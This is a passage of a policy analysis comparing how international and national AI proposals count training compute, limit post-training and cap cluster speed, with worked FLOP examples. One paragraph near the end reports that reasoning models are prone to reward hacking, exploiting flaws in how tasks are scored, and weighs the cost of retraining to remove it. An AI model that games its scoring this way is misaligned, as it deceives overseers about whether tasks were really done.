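The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when they are needed. The repeated operations do not make the model more capable.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model has produced, is more contentious. Epoch AI reports that generating such data for the language model phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, though Epoch calls this a rather extreme case. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them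 all to find those ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers often cannot distinguish it from other public text.

Erben and colleagues would exempt the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because such data resembles an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include. They would count the compute for data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP of search, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, since the model has to generate attempts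 before it can learn from them, and developers are spending more on it.

Developers also train auxiliary models, such as reward models that grade those attempts. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train them. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the grading largely determines what the main model learns. The amount of compute this exemption omits varies widely. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, Erben and colleagues estimate that an entire stage of training on preferred answers took 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model.

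Merging raises a different problem because capability does not add up across models as compute does. A developer can average the parameters of several models into one, or build a larger model out of several smaller ones. The European Commission adds together the compute used to train all the parameters that go into the merged model. Erben and colleagues do the same for averaged models, counting any common ancestor once, but for a larger model built from existing ones they would count only the largest component. A model built from four separately trained components of 3 × 10²³ FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 3 × 10²³ FLOP under theirs. They acknowledge that their rule could allow developers to hide compute, and would reconsider it if developers began to do so.

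Counting rules also need a cut-off for small amounts of compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. Erben and colleagues would let a developer ignore minor items that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

### Aguirre's compute causal graph

Aguirre, in the *Appendixes* to his essay, replaces such lists with a single principle, which is to count every computation that could have changed a given output of an AI model. He calls these computations the compute causal graph. They include producing the output, training the model, and preparing the data. If another AI model produced some of that data, that model's training also counts, and so on backwards. A computation whose influence is unclear counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had none.

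The chain stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. A model trained only on human writing therefore has the same total under Aguirre's rule as under the usual method. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original model as well as the fine-tuning, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Compute spent on trials that a person examined and rejected does not count.

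The principle has the advantage of covering techniques that nobody has invented yet, but its cut-off is unclear because Aguirre gives no test of what makes a change significant. Much of the public internet now contains text that people wrote with some help from AI. If the compute behind AI text still counts after light editing, the total for almost any model trained on recent web pages includes the compute of the largest chatbots, and the measure hardly distinguishes one model from another. If light editing is enough to exclude that compute, a developer could avoid most of the count with little effort.

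The exemption for failed trials is also fragile, because it depends on a person choosing the best version. When software chooses among a thousand trial versions, a different result in any one of them could have changed the final model, so on a literal reading they all count. If an AI system also designed the trials, its own training would count too. Totals under Aguirre's rule would therefore rise as developers automated their research, even if the final training runs stayed the same size. Someone worried about AI improving AI might consider that a merit.

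Dalrymple's scheme traces the chain back in much the same way but stops at September 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and counts all computation since then. A developer who starts from random parameters and uses only data that provably existed before that date has nothing further to count. Inspectors could apply this cutoff far more easily than a test of human significance, but a model trained on newer data loses the exemption even if people wrote that data entirely by themselves.

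### One distilled model under three rules

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI divides the compute used to create a distilled model into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs.

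In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a teacher model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this training, close to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which takes 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Software discards the worse half. The developer keeps the remaining 1 trillion tokens unpublished and mixes them with 4 trillion tokens of human writing. Training a student model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP.

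| Rule | What counts | Total FLOP | Compared with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Training the student | 9 × 10²² | Below |
| European Commission | The above, plus all the text the teacher wrote | 3.7 × 10²³ | Below |
| Aguirre | The above, plus training the teacher | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | Above |

Under the narrow rule, the student uses less than a tenth of the permitted compute. Under Aguirre's rule, it uses more than four times the limit, and making the student smaller could not fix this, because the teacher's compute alone exceeds the limit. If people had substantially rewritten the teacher's text before the student was trained on it, Aguirre's rule would not count the teacher's compute, and its total would also be 9 × 10²².

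Aguirre's proposed cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, however, not 10²⁴, and the student would be about 220 times below it. The MIRI draft's articles on training contain no rule for counting distillation, but its definition of a training run suggests the narrow count, which would put the student 11 times below that draft's limit. Aguirre's cap is therefore about 20 times looser than MIRI's for this model, although the caps themselves differ by a factor of 1,000. For a model trained only on human text, Aguirre's cap is the full 1,000 times looser.

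Scher and colleagues base their chart of existing models on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch AI says these estimates combine pre-training and post-training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. A government that chose a threshold using these estimates and then adopted a broader counting rule would ban more models than it intended.

### Legal gaps and proposed repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can produce a more capable model without a matching increase in counted compute: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding them, and spending more compute on each answer. It compares the AI Act, a vetoed Californian bill and a since-rescinded American executive order. Only the AI Act clearly included fine-tuning in general, and none of the three dealt adequately with reuse, which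 includes distillation.

For reuse, they recommend two changes. The first would regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, on the assumption that reuse saves up to about nine-tenths of the compute. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the two changes give opposite results for the student above. The first would regulate the student because its teacher exceeds the limit, but the second would not, because the student's 9 × 10²² FLOP is just below the lowered limit of 10²³.

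Reported savings from distillation vary widely, so no single adjustment fits every case. Researchers distilled one small language model, MiniMA, with 50 times less compute. In other experiments, the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, which would justify lowering the threshold by a factor of 2.5. The first repair does not require such an estimate, but a regulator can apply it only if it knows about the teacher model.

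Their other recommendations also correct for the compute saved. Adding new parameters to a trained model saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, so they would lower the threshold for such models to half its usual level, or to a fifth to be cautious. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, which is roughly where scaling laws predict a measurable improvement. They would ignore smaller amounts because regulators could not track the tens of thousands of small modifications that people make to public models.

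The proposal to count compute at the time of use is the least convincing. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 100 times as much training, and they would add that equivalent to the training total. But the user often decides how long a model works on an answer, months after training has finished, so a regulator cannot use a total that depends on later use to decide in advance whether to allow a run. Erben and colleagues leave such use out of the training count because it happens downstream of the developer.

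The European Commission's guidelines appeared a few months later and settled several of these questions. Developers must count the compute behind reused parameters, including when they expand an existing model. A separate rule determines when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its developer. For distillation, the guidelines explicitly exempt the compute used to train the parent model, so the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos identified remains and is now official policy.

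That choice is practical partly because a developer who buys access to another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset made using 17 models, many of them closed. Even with full information, nobody knows how to divide a teacher's compute among its students in proportion to what each learned. And a student that is no better than a teacher already in public use may add little danger.

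That last argument fails when the student model outperforms its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a method called kickstarting, in which a new model learns from a trained model's demonstrations and may then surpass it. In one experiment, a game-playing agent trained this way needed about a tenth of the usual training steps to match one trained from scratch, and ended up performing 42 percent better. A developer who repeated the process several times might make considerable progress while keeping every run under a limit that counts each run separately.

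Inspectors under an international agreement could count the teacher's compute more easily than the European Commission could, because they would already have compute records for every large model trained after the agreement took effect. Under the MIRI draft, they could also limit distillation without counting the teacher's compute. The draft allows only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, and its list of training methods includes data generation, so inspectors could refuse a run that relied on a powerful teacher. The student in the example would need their approval, but a student trained with less than 10²² FLOP would not, however large its teacher was.

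## Limits on post-training compute

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP leaves open what people may do with models that have already used more. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the limit counts only new operations, a developer could train Llama for another 9 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the model is already past the limit. If the limit counts all the compute that went into the parameters, Llama has already used forty times the limit, and even an hour of fine-tuning to correct a fault would be illegal.

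In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues avoid both outcomes by setting a separate, lower limit for post-training.

### The rule for pre-agreement models

The draft allows models that predate the agreement to stay in use, but it counts any further training of them as post-training, even if the developer only resumes pre-training on more text. A post-training run may not exceed 10²³ FLOP, and above 10²² FLOP it needs the same approval as any other run.

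People may keep old models mostly because inspectors could not find every copy. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a copy fits on a single disk. Large modifications are easier to prevent because they need many chips. A run of 10²³ FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three days. On 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, it would take about 73 days on the draft's assumptions.

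The concession also rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement, as of August 2025, that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. If a model could do that, limits on training would come too late, and they accept that governments would then need more invasive controls on inference. But the draft exempts every model that exists when the agreement takes effect, not only those of 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* considers a delay of one to two years. A developer who saw the agreement coming would have a strong reason to finish the largest run it could before the deadline. If a run were only half finished by then, the partly trained model would arguably count as an existing model, so its developer could add no more than 10²³ FLOP.

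Neither document derives the figure of 10²³ FLOP, and the draft describes its numbers in general as guesses. The figure equals 0.1 percent of the original training compute for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.25 percent for Llama, and 10 percent for a model right at the strict threshold.

The more parameters a model activates for each token, the fewer tokens a developer can train it on with that compute. By the standard formula, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train Llama on about 41 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 activates only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it could be trained on about 450 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B activates about 5 billion and could be trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a fifth as many as Llama's pre-training used. The limit is therefore much looser for sparse models like DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B than for a dense one like Llama.

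Oddly, the rule lets a developer add only 10²³ FLOP to a small model from 2024, but use ten times as much to train a new model from scratch. This does little harm, since a developer who wants the larger allowance can train a new model instead.

### One run or the sum of several

The draft bans "any post-training run exceeding" 10²³ FLOP, and defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Neither the definitions nor the article on training requires successive runs to be added together, so the limit seems to apply to each run separately. *Article IV*, a parallel draft on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same wording.

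On that reading, a developer could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP to an existing model in ten runs of 9.9 × 10²² FLOP each. Post-training normally comes in several stages, so this would not require a trick. The main safeguard is the approval process, in which either the American or the Chinese inspectors could object to a fourth run in a row. The parallel draft has a weaker safeguard, because a run may go ahead if the authority neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days.

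Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval and no report. A hundred of them could together add almost 10²⁴ FLOP. They would take about two years on 16 H100s, which would deter most people, but might take only a few days in a large declared facility. Inspectors there monitor how the chips are used and would probably notice the pattern, but they could not easily point to a rule that it broke. The closest rule restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but repeating an ordinary run takes no research.

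The same gap affects new models. A developer could pre-train one with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then post-train it several times.

If the limit instead applied to the sum of all runs, every existing model would have a lifetime allowance of 10²³ FLOP. This would close the gap but make record-keeping difficult. Thousands of people modify copies of open models, and someone who downloads a modified copy would have to know how much training all its previous owners had done, including runs too small to report. The allowance would also have to last as long as the halt. Spread over 20 years, it would be about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a month, enough to train Llama on about 170 million tokens. That would be enough for corrections, but not to teach the model much about two decades of events.

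A better rule would count successive runs by the same developer on the same parameters as one run. This would stop a company from splitting a large run into small ones, and nobody would have to trace the history of every copy on the internet. Developers could still pass a model from one to the next, each adding 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors would need the power to refuse approval when they suspected this.

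### Relative limits, cumulative limits and licences

European law also treats some modified models as new ones, but this triggers legal duties rather than a ban. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, must document it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

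The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. It also says the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The two approaches diverge most for the largest models:

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI limit as a share of the original | One third of the original (FLOP) |
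|---|---|---|---|
| At MIRI's strict threshold | 10²⁴ | 10% | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.25% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would impose duties on people who modify large models while exempting those who make the same change to small ones. That is a sensible argument about fairness, but an agreement meant to stop progress at the frontier is supposed to be strictest with the largest models.

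A modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for others. This limit is usually stricter than the normal one. For example, someone modifying a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train may use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider if the original figure is known, but only 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it isn't.

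A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties that mostly cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks, because the Commission does not expect the original developer to foresee how such a large change would affect those risks.

Like the MIRI draft, the guidelines do not specify whether several modifications by one company count together towards the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out this gap in the guidelines and advises companies to keep a running total, because the AI Act elsewhere refers to the cumulative compute used for training. It also notes that below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, who may know nothing about the change.

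SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes this count as cumulative. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train a frontier model, so someone who downloads a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and adds 10²⁴ would probably not qualify.

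An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for such cases. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model once the compute passed a level set by a state body. The bill also counted giving a model access to tools and removing its safeguards as post-training modifications, though neither necessarily takes any training compute. The MIRI limit, by contrast, applies only to changes in the parameters.

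*A Narrow Path* sets no numerical limit on post-training compute. It instead requires a licence for modifications that increase capability, which Koopmanschap and Barten list in their comparison only as "Yes". This rule would cover a run that uses little compute but greatly increases capability, which every compute limit misses. But someone has to judge the increase, and before the run they can only predict it. Such predictions are unreliable, which is the main reason for regulating compute. Almost any useful fine-tuning also makes a model better at something, so a regulator would have to decide how much improvement requires a licence.

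### How much post-training adds

Tom Davidson and three co-authors estimated these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

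These estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each gain applied to a benchmark that suited the technique, so a fivefold gain on one test did not make a model equivalent in general to one five times larger. Some techniques, such as better prompting, changed no parameters, so the limit from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would not affect them. MIRI cites the study only as a sign that the effect of post-training is uncertain.

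DeepSeek gave unusually precise figures for such training in a 2025 article in *Nature*. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. The run used 512 H800s for about 198 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit speed but slower connections between chips. At full speed, the chips would have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 to 40 percent utilisation, they would have performed between 7 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the MIRI limit.

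During that run, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students rose from 16 percent to more than 70 percent. DeepSeek had used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, and R1-Zero took another 0.1 million, less than 4 percent of that. The main reinforcement learning for R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or between 3 × 10²² and 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below the limit.

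Scher and colleagues cite estimates for V3 and R1 that differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, which suggests that the post-training was larger. But both estimates are heavily rounded, and the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip-hours are better evidence.

Under the European rule, an outside company that turned V3 into R1-Zero would have used about a ninth of the compute that normally makes a modifier a provider. The Commission could still decide that the modification was significant, because the rule's threshold is only indicative, but it could not have relied on the compute test to detect the change. The run would also have fallen below the 15 percent of original compute above which Pistillo and Villalobos propose to count fine-tuning. They based that threshold on scaling laws that describe gains from pre-training, but reinforcement learning on problems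 with checkable answers can improve a model much faster, at least in mathematics and programming.

Developers have since used far more compute for post-training. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in total split its compute the same way, reinforcement learning would use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 500 times the MIRI limit. The limit would stop anyone from improving an old model on that scale.

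It is less clear how much a large run adds beyond a small one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. With enough attempts, though, the original model solved at least as many problems as the trained one. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Developers have since used much larger runs, which may well add more.

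If the finding holds, it has mixed implications for a limit on post-training. The original model would restrict what post-training can achieve, so fine-tuning alone could not turn an old model into a superintelligence. But a modest run might also be enough to achieve much of what post-training can.

### Whether 10²³ FLOP is the right level

The limit is probably low enough for models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning. Adding 10²³ FLOP to a stage that used 5 × 10²⁵ increases it by 0.2 percent, which is unlikely to change the model's general capabilities much with known methods. The limit is too high for a strong pre-trained model that has had little or no reasoning training. R1-Zero shows that such a model can improve greatly with about 10²³ FLOP, which costs roughly $126,000 to rent by the conversion used earlier. The draft's exemption covers many open models, and some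 developers release the pre-trained version alongside the finished one.

New methods are the other danger. Scher and colleagues warn that a discovery making much better use of fine-tuning could put the whole agreement at risk, perhaps with little notice. They rely on the research restrictions and the list of approved techniques to guard against this. But nobody checks runs below 10²² FLOP against that list, so a method ten times as efficient as DeepSeek's could produce a similar improvement without oversight.

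The two thresholds would also do little to stop someone from training an open model to help with one dangerous task. All of the preference training for Tülu 405B took 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the amount that requires approval, and training a smaller model on a narrow skill can take far less.

The same figure suggests that 10²³ FLOP leaves plenty of room for ordinary safety fixes, since a developer could repeat Tülu's stage 200 times within the limit. Adapting a model to a new field takes more compute because the model has to learn from a large body of text. Meta made Code Llama by training its Llama 2 models further, mostly on computer code. The 34-billion-parameter version trained on about 500 billion tokens, which works out to 10²³ FLOP, right at the limit. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on about a trillion tokens, which works out to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and would have needed an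 exemption.

Lowering the limit to 10²² FLOP would have stopped R1-Zero and still allowed twenty stages like Tülu's, but it would also rule out both of these Code Llama models and many other useful adaptations. The draft already provides a middle option by requiring inspectors to approve each run between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. They could allow a company to train a model on medical records and refuse a company that wants to improve a model's general reasoning. They would need instructions to judge a run's purpose as well as its techniques, because DeepSeek's methods predate the agreement and could well be on the approved list.

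Some safety problems may take more compute to fix than any limit of this size would allow. Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models are especially prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. If a developer could not remove this behavior with a little extra training, the obvious remedy would be to go back to an earlier copy of the model and redo the reinforcement learning with better scoring. For a model whose reinforcement learning had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this would take 500 times the compute the limit allows.

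The draft's provision for exceptions might cover such a repair. Its closest example is safety evaluations, which only test a model, but the list of examples is open-ended. The harder problem is that a run large enough to replace a model's reinforcement learning could also make the model more capable, and inspectors might not find out until the run was finished.

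## Limits on processing speed

Limits on training and post-training compute make a forbidden run illegal but not physically difficult, and they do not cover the use of a finished model. A limit in FLOP/s can address either gap. Capping the FLOP/s of a cluster, a group of chips that can work together, limits how quickly anyone could complete a training run. Capping the FLOP/s of a running model limits how much computation per second goes into its outputs.

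People easily confuse limits on hardware with limits on a model's output rate because both are given in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for Aguirre in the same row, as strict limits on processing speed. The figure in *A Narrow Path* limits hardware, while Aguirre's limits the rate at which a model produces outputs. Aguirre's plan sets no maximum size for a cluster that only trains models.

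### The proposed levels

One rule in the table below is no longer in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required the owners of very large clusters to report them.

| Source | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | Clusters | Declaration and monitoring |
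| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ | 100 | Hardware | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | Clusters with fast connections | Regular remote permission |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | Running models | Reporting |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | Hardware | Prohibition |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | Running models | Prohibition |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | Single data centres | Reporting |

The conversions use the H100's 16-bit rating and would change with the number format, which not every proposal specifies. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* that proposes his limits, equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100 of them would reach less than a quarter of the limit. They get close to it only in 4-bit arithmetic. A company with 200 B200s would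 therefore be well under the limit in 16-bit arithmetic but well over it in 4-bit.

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840, in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score stays the same.

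The American rule had a similar ambiguity. xAI's 100,000 H100s in Memphis come to 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just short of the reporting level, and to about twice that in 8-bit. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, explains that the rule also applied only to chips in a single data centre with connections of 100 gigabits per second. A developer who spread a run over several sites would not have had to report any of them if each stayed below the limit. The same analysis cites research at Google and elsewhere on training models across scattered sites with slower connections. California's vetoed bill of 2024 copied both the reporting level and the connection speed.

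### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft has the lowest speed limit and the most careful definition. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. Under the third condition, 100 H100s in ten different houses linked over ordinary broadband would be a covered cluster, whereas the American rule would not have covered a far larger number of chips arranged in the same way.

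Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people who own chips and have a home connection do not form a cluster by accident. They chose 16 H100s partly because a set cost around $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

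Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single server with eight newer B200 chips is also over the limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents, so a company that bought one would have to put it in a declared facility. The company could still own the server and use it remotely, the way many firms already use cloud computing.

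The definition covers every modern supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather, because Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other fast chips. They ask only whether someone could configure the hardware to train or run AI. Intelligence agencies and armies also have data centres that exceed the limit but do no AI work, and the draft allows less intrusive checks for these.

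The draft's limit determines which chips inspectors monitor. It does not cap the size of a cluster in a declared facility, so a country may keep 100,000 H100s in one building if it lets inspectors in.

### How long a training run would take

A limit on total training compute and a limit on speed together imply a minimum time:

time in seconds = training limit in FLOP ÷ (speed in FLOP/s × utilisation)

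Dividing *A Narrow Path*'s strict limit of 10²⁷ FLOP by its strict speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s gives 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years at full utilisation. Its two regulated levels give the same time. Both of Aguirre's pairs give 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. In the table below, only the first and last times for the MIRI draft appear in a proposal. The others were calculated with the formula.

| Hardware | Training compute | At full speed | At 40 percent utilisation |
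|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 16 H100s | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| MIRI draft, 16 H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| MIRI draft, 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days | 9.5 months |
| Aguirre, 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days | 9.5 months |
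| Executive Order 14110, 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 29 days |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, which cancel out, so its results match the full-speed column.

Under the MIRI draft, anyone with 16 H100s in an office could reach the regulated threshold of 10²² FLOP in one to three weeks. Going above that level would require approval, but no inspector would be there to detect an unapproved run. The hardware limit therefore does almost nothing to enforce the regulated threshold. It does much more to enforce the strict threshold, which would take two to five years to reach on the same hardware. A run that long is hard to keep secret, and the model would probably be outdated by the time it was finished. A patient government could still do it, so Scher and colleagues are right to call such a run only "somewhat impractical".

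The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP falls in between, taking two and a half to six months to reach. A company that wants to upgrade an old open model could easily wait that long, and R1-Zero shows how much a run of about that size can improve a model.

Under *A Narrow Path*, an owner just below the hardware licence level would have about 100 H100s and would need at least three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level that requires a training licence. Unlicensed hardware is therefore too slow for almost any run the plan regulates. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just below 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four to ten months, a long but plausible run, without asking a remote supervisor for permission. The same cluster would need over 30 years to reach his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the lack of a permission requirement affects only his reporting duty.

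These protections depend on adopting each plan's training and hardware limits together. Suppose a government adopted the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but supervised only clusters above Aguirre's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An unsupervised cluster of 1,000 H100s could then complete a prohibited run in 12 to 29 days. Lowering the training limit by a factor of 1,000 without lowering the hardware limit would mostly produce a rule that people could break unnoticed. The protections also depend on finding clusters that exceed the hardware limit. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that satellites can spot facilities smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden cluster of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁷ FLOP in eight years.

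### What a hardware limit does to legal clusters

The ratio between total training compute and processing speed in Aguirre's plan seems deliberate. According to a note in Keep the Future Human, a cluster running at the reporting speed would reach the reporting level for training in several months, which is about how long a large run normally takes.

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is much tighter than its limit on training compute. At 40 percent utilisation, the largest legal cluster would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and few developers would spend that long on one model. In four months, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Unless a developer could combine several clusters, the plan's effective ceiling would therefore be closer to 10²⁶ FLOP than to 10²⁷. That would make it much stricter than Aguirre's plan, which has the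 same training limit.

Introducing the limit would also be disruptive. xAI's Memphis cluster was ten times as fast in 2024 as the limit would allow, and science unrelated to AI could be affected. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a theoretical 16-bit speed of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, although researchers mostly use it for simulations with numbers longer than 16 bits. Frontier would need an exemption or fewer chips.

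A cap on legal clusters gives other countries time to react if one of them abandons the agreement. With 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten months. With 100,000, it takes a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes seven hours. Since the MIRI draft allows clusters of that size, its inspectors might have less than a working day to notice and stop a prohibited run.

Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors restrict the speed of declared chips, their memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory), the number formats they may use, and the connections between them. Restricting the connections is probably the most useful. With 2025 methods, training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, because the chips must keep combining their corrections to the model. Chips with slow connections can therefore run existing models but cannot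 practically train a large new one. The draft also lets the governing council cap yearly chip production, so that no country can build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre relies more on the chips themselves. He describes chips that carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would cap the size of any group that can train together. The chips could also be metered, so that they stop after performing the amount of computation licensed by a supervisor, by default the company that sold them. Several supervisors could share this power, so that no company or government could switch off a data centre alone. He points out that IBM and Intel already sell processors with extra capacity that they unlock remotely.

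### Compute spent while a model runs

None of this limits what people do with a model that already exists. A reasoning model usually gives better answers when it writes out more steps or makes several attempts, and this extra computation does not count toward its training total.

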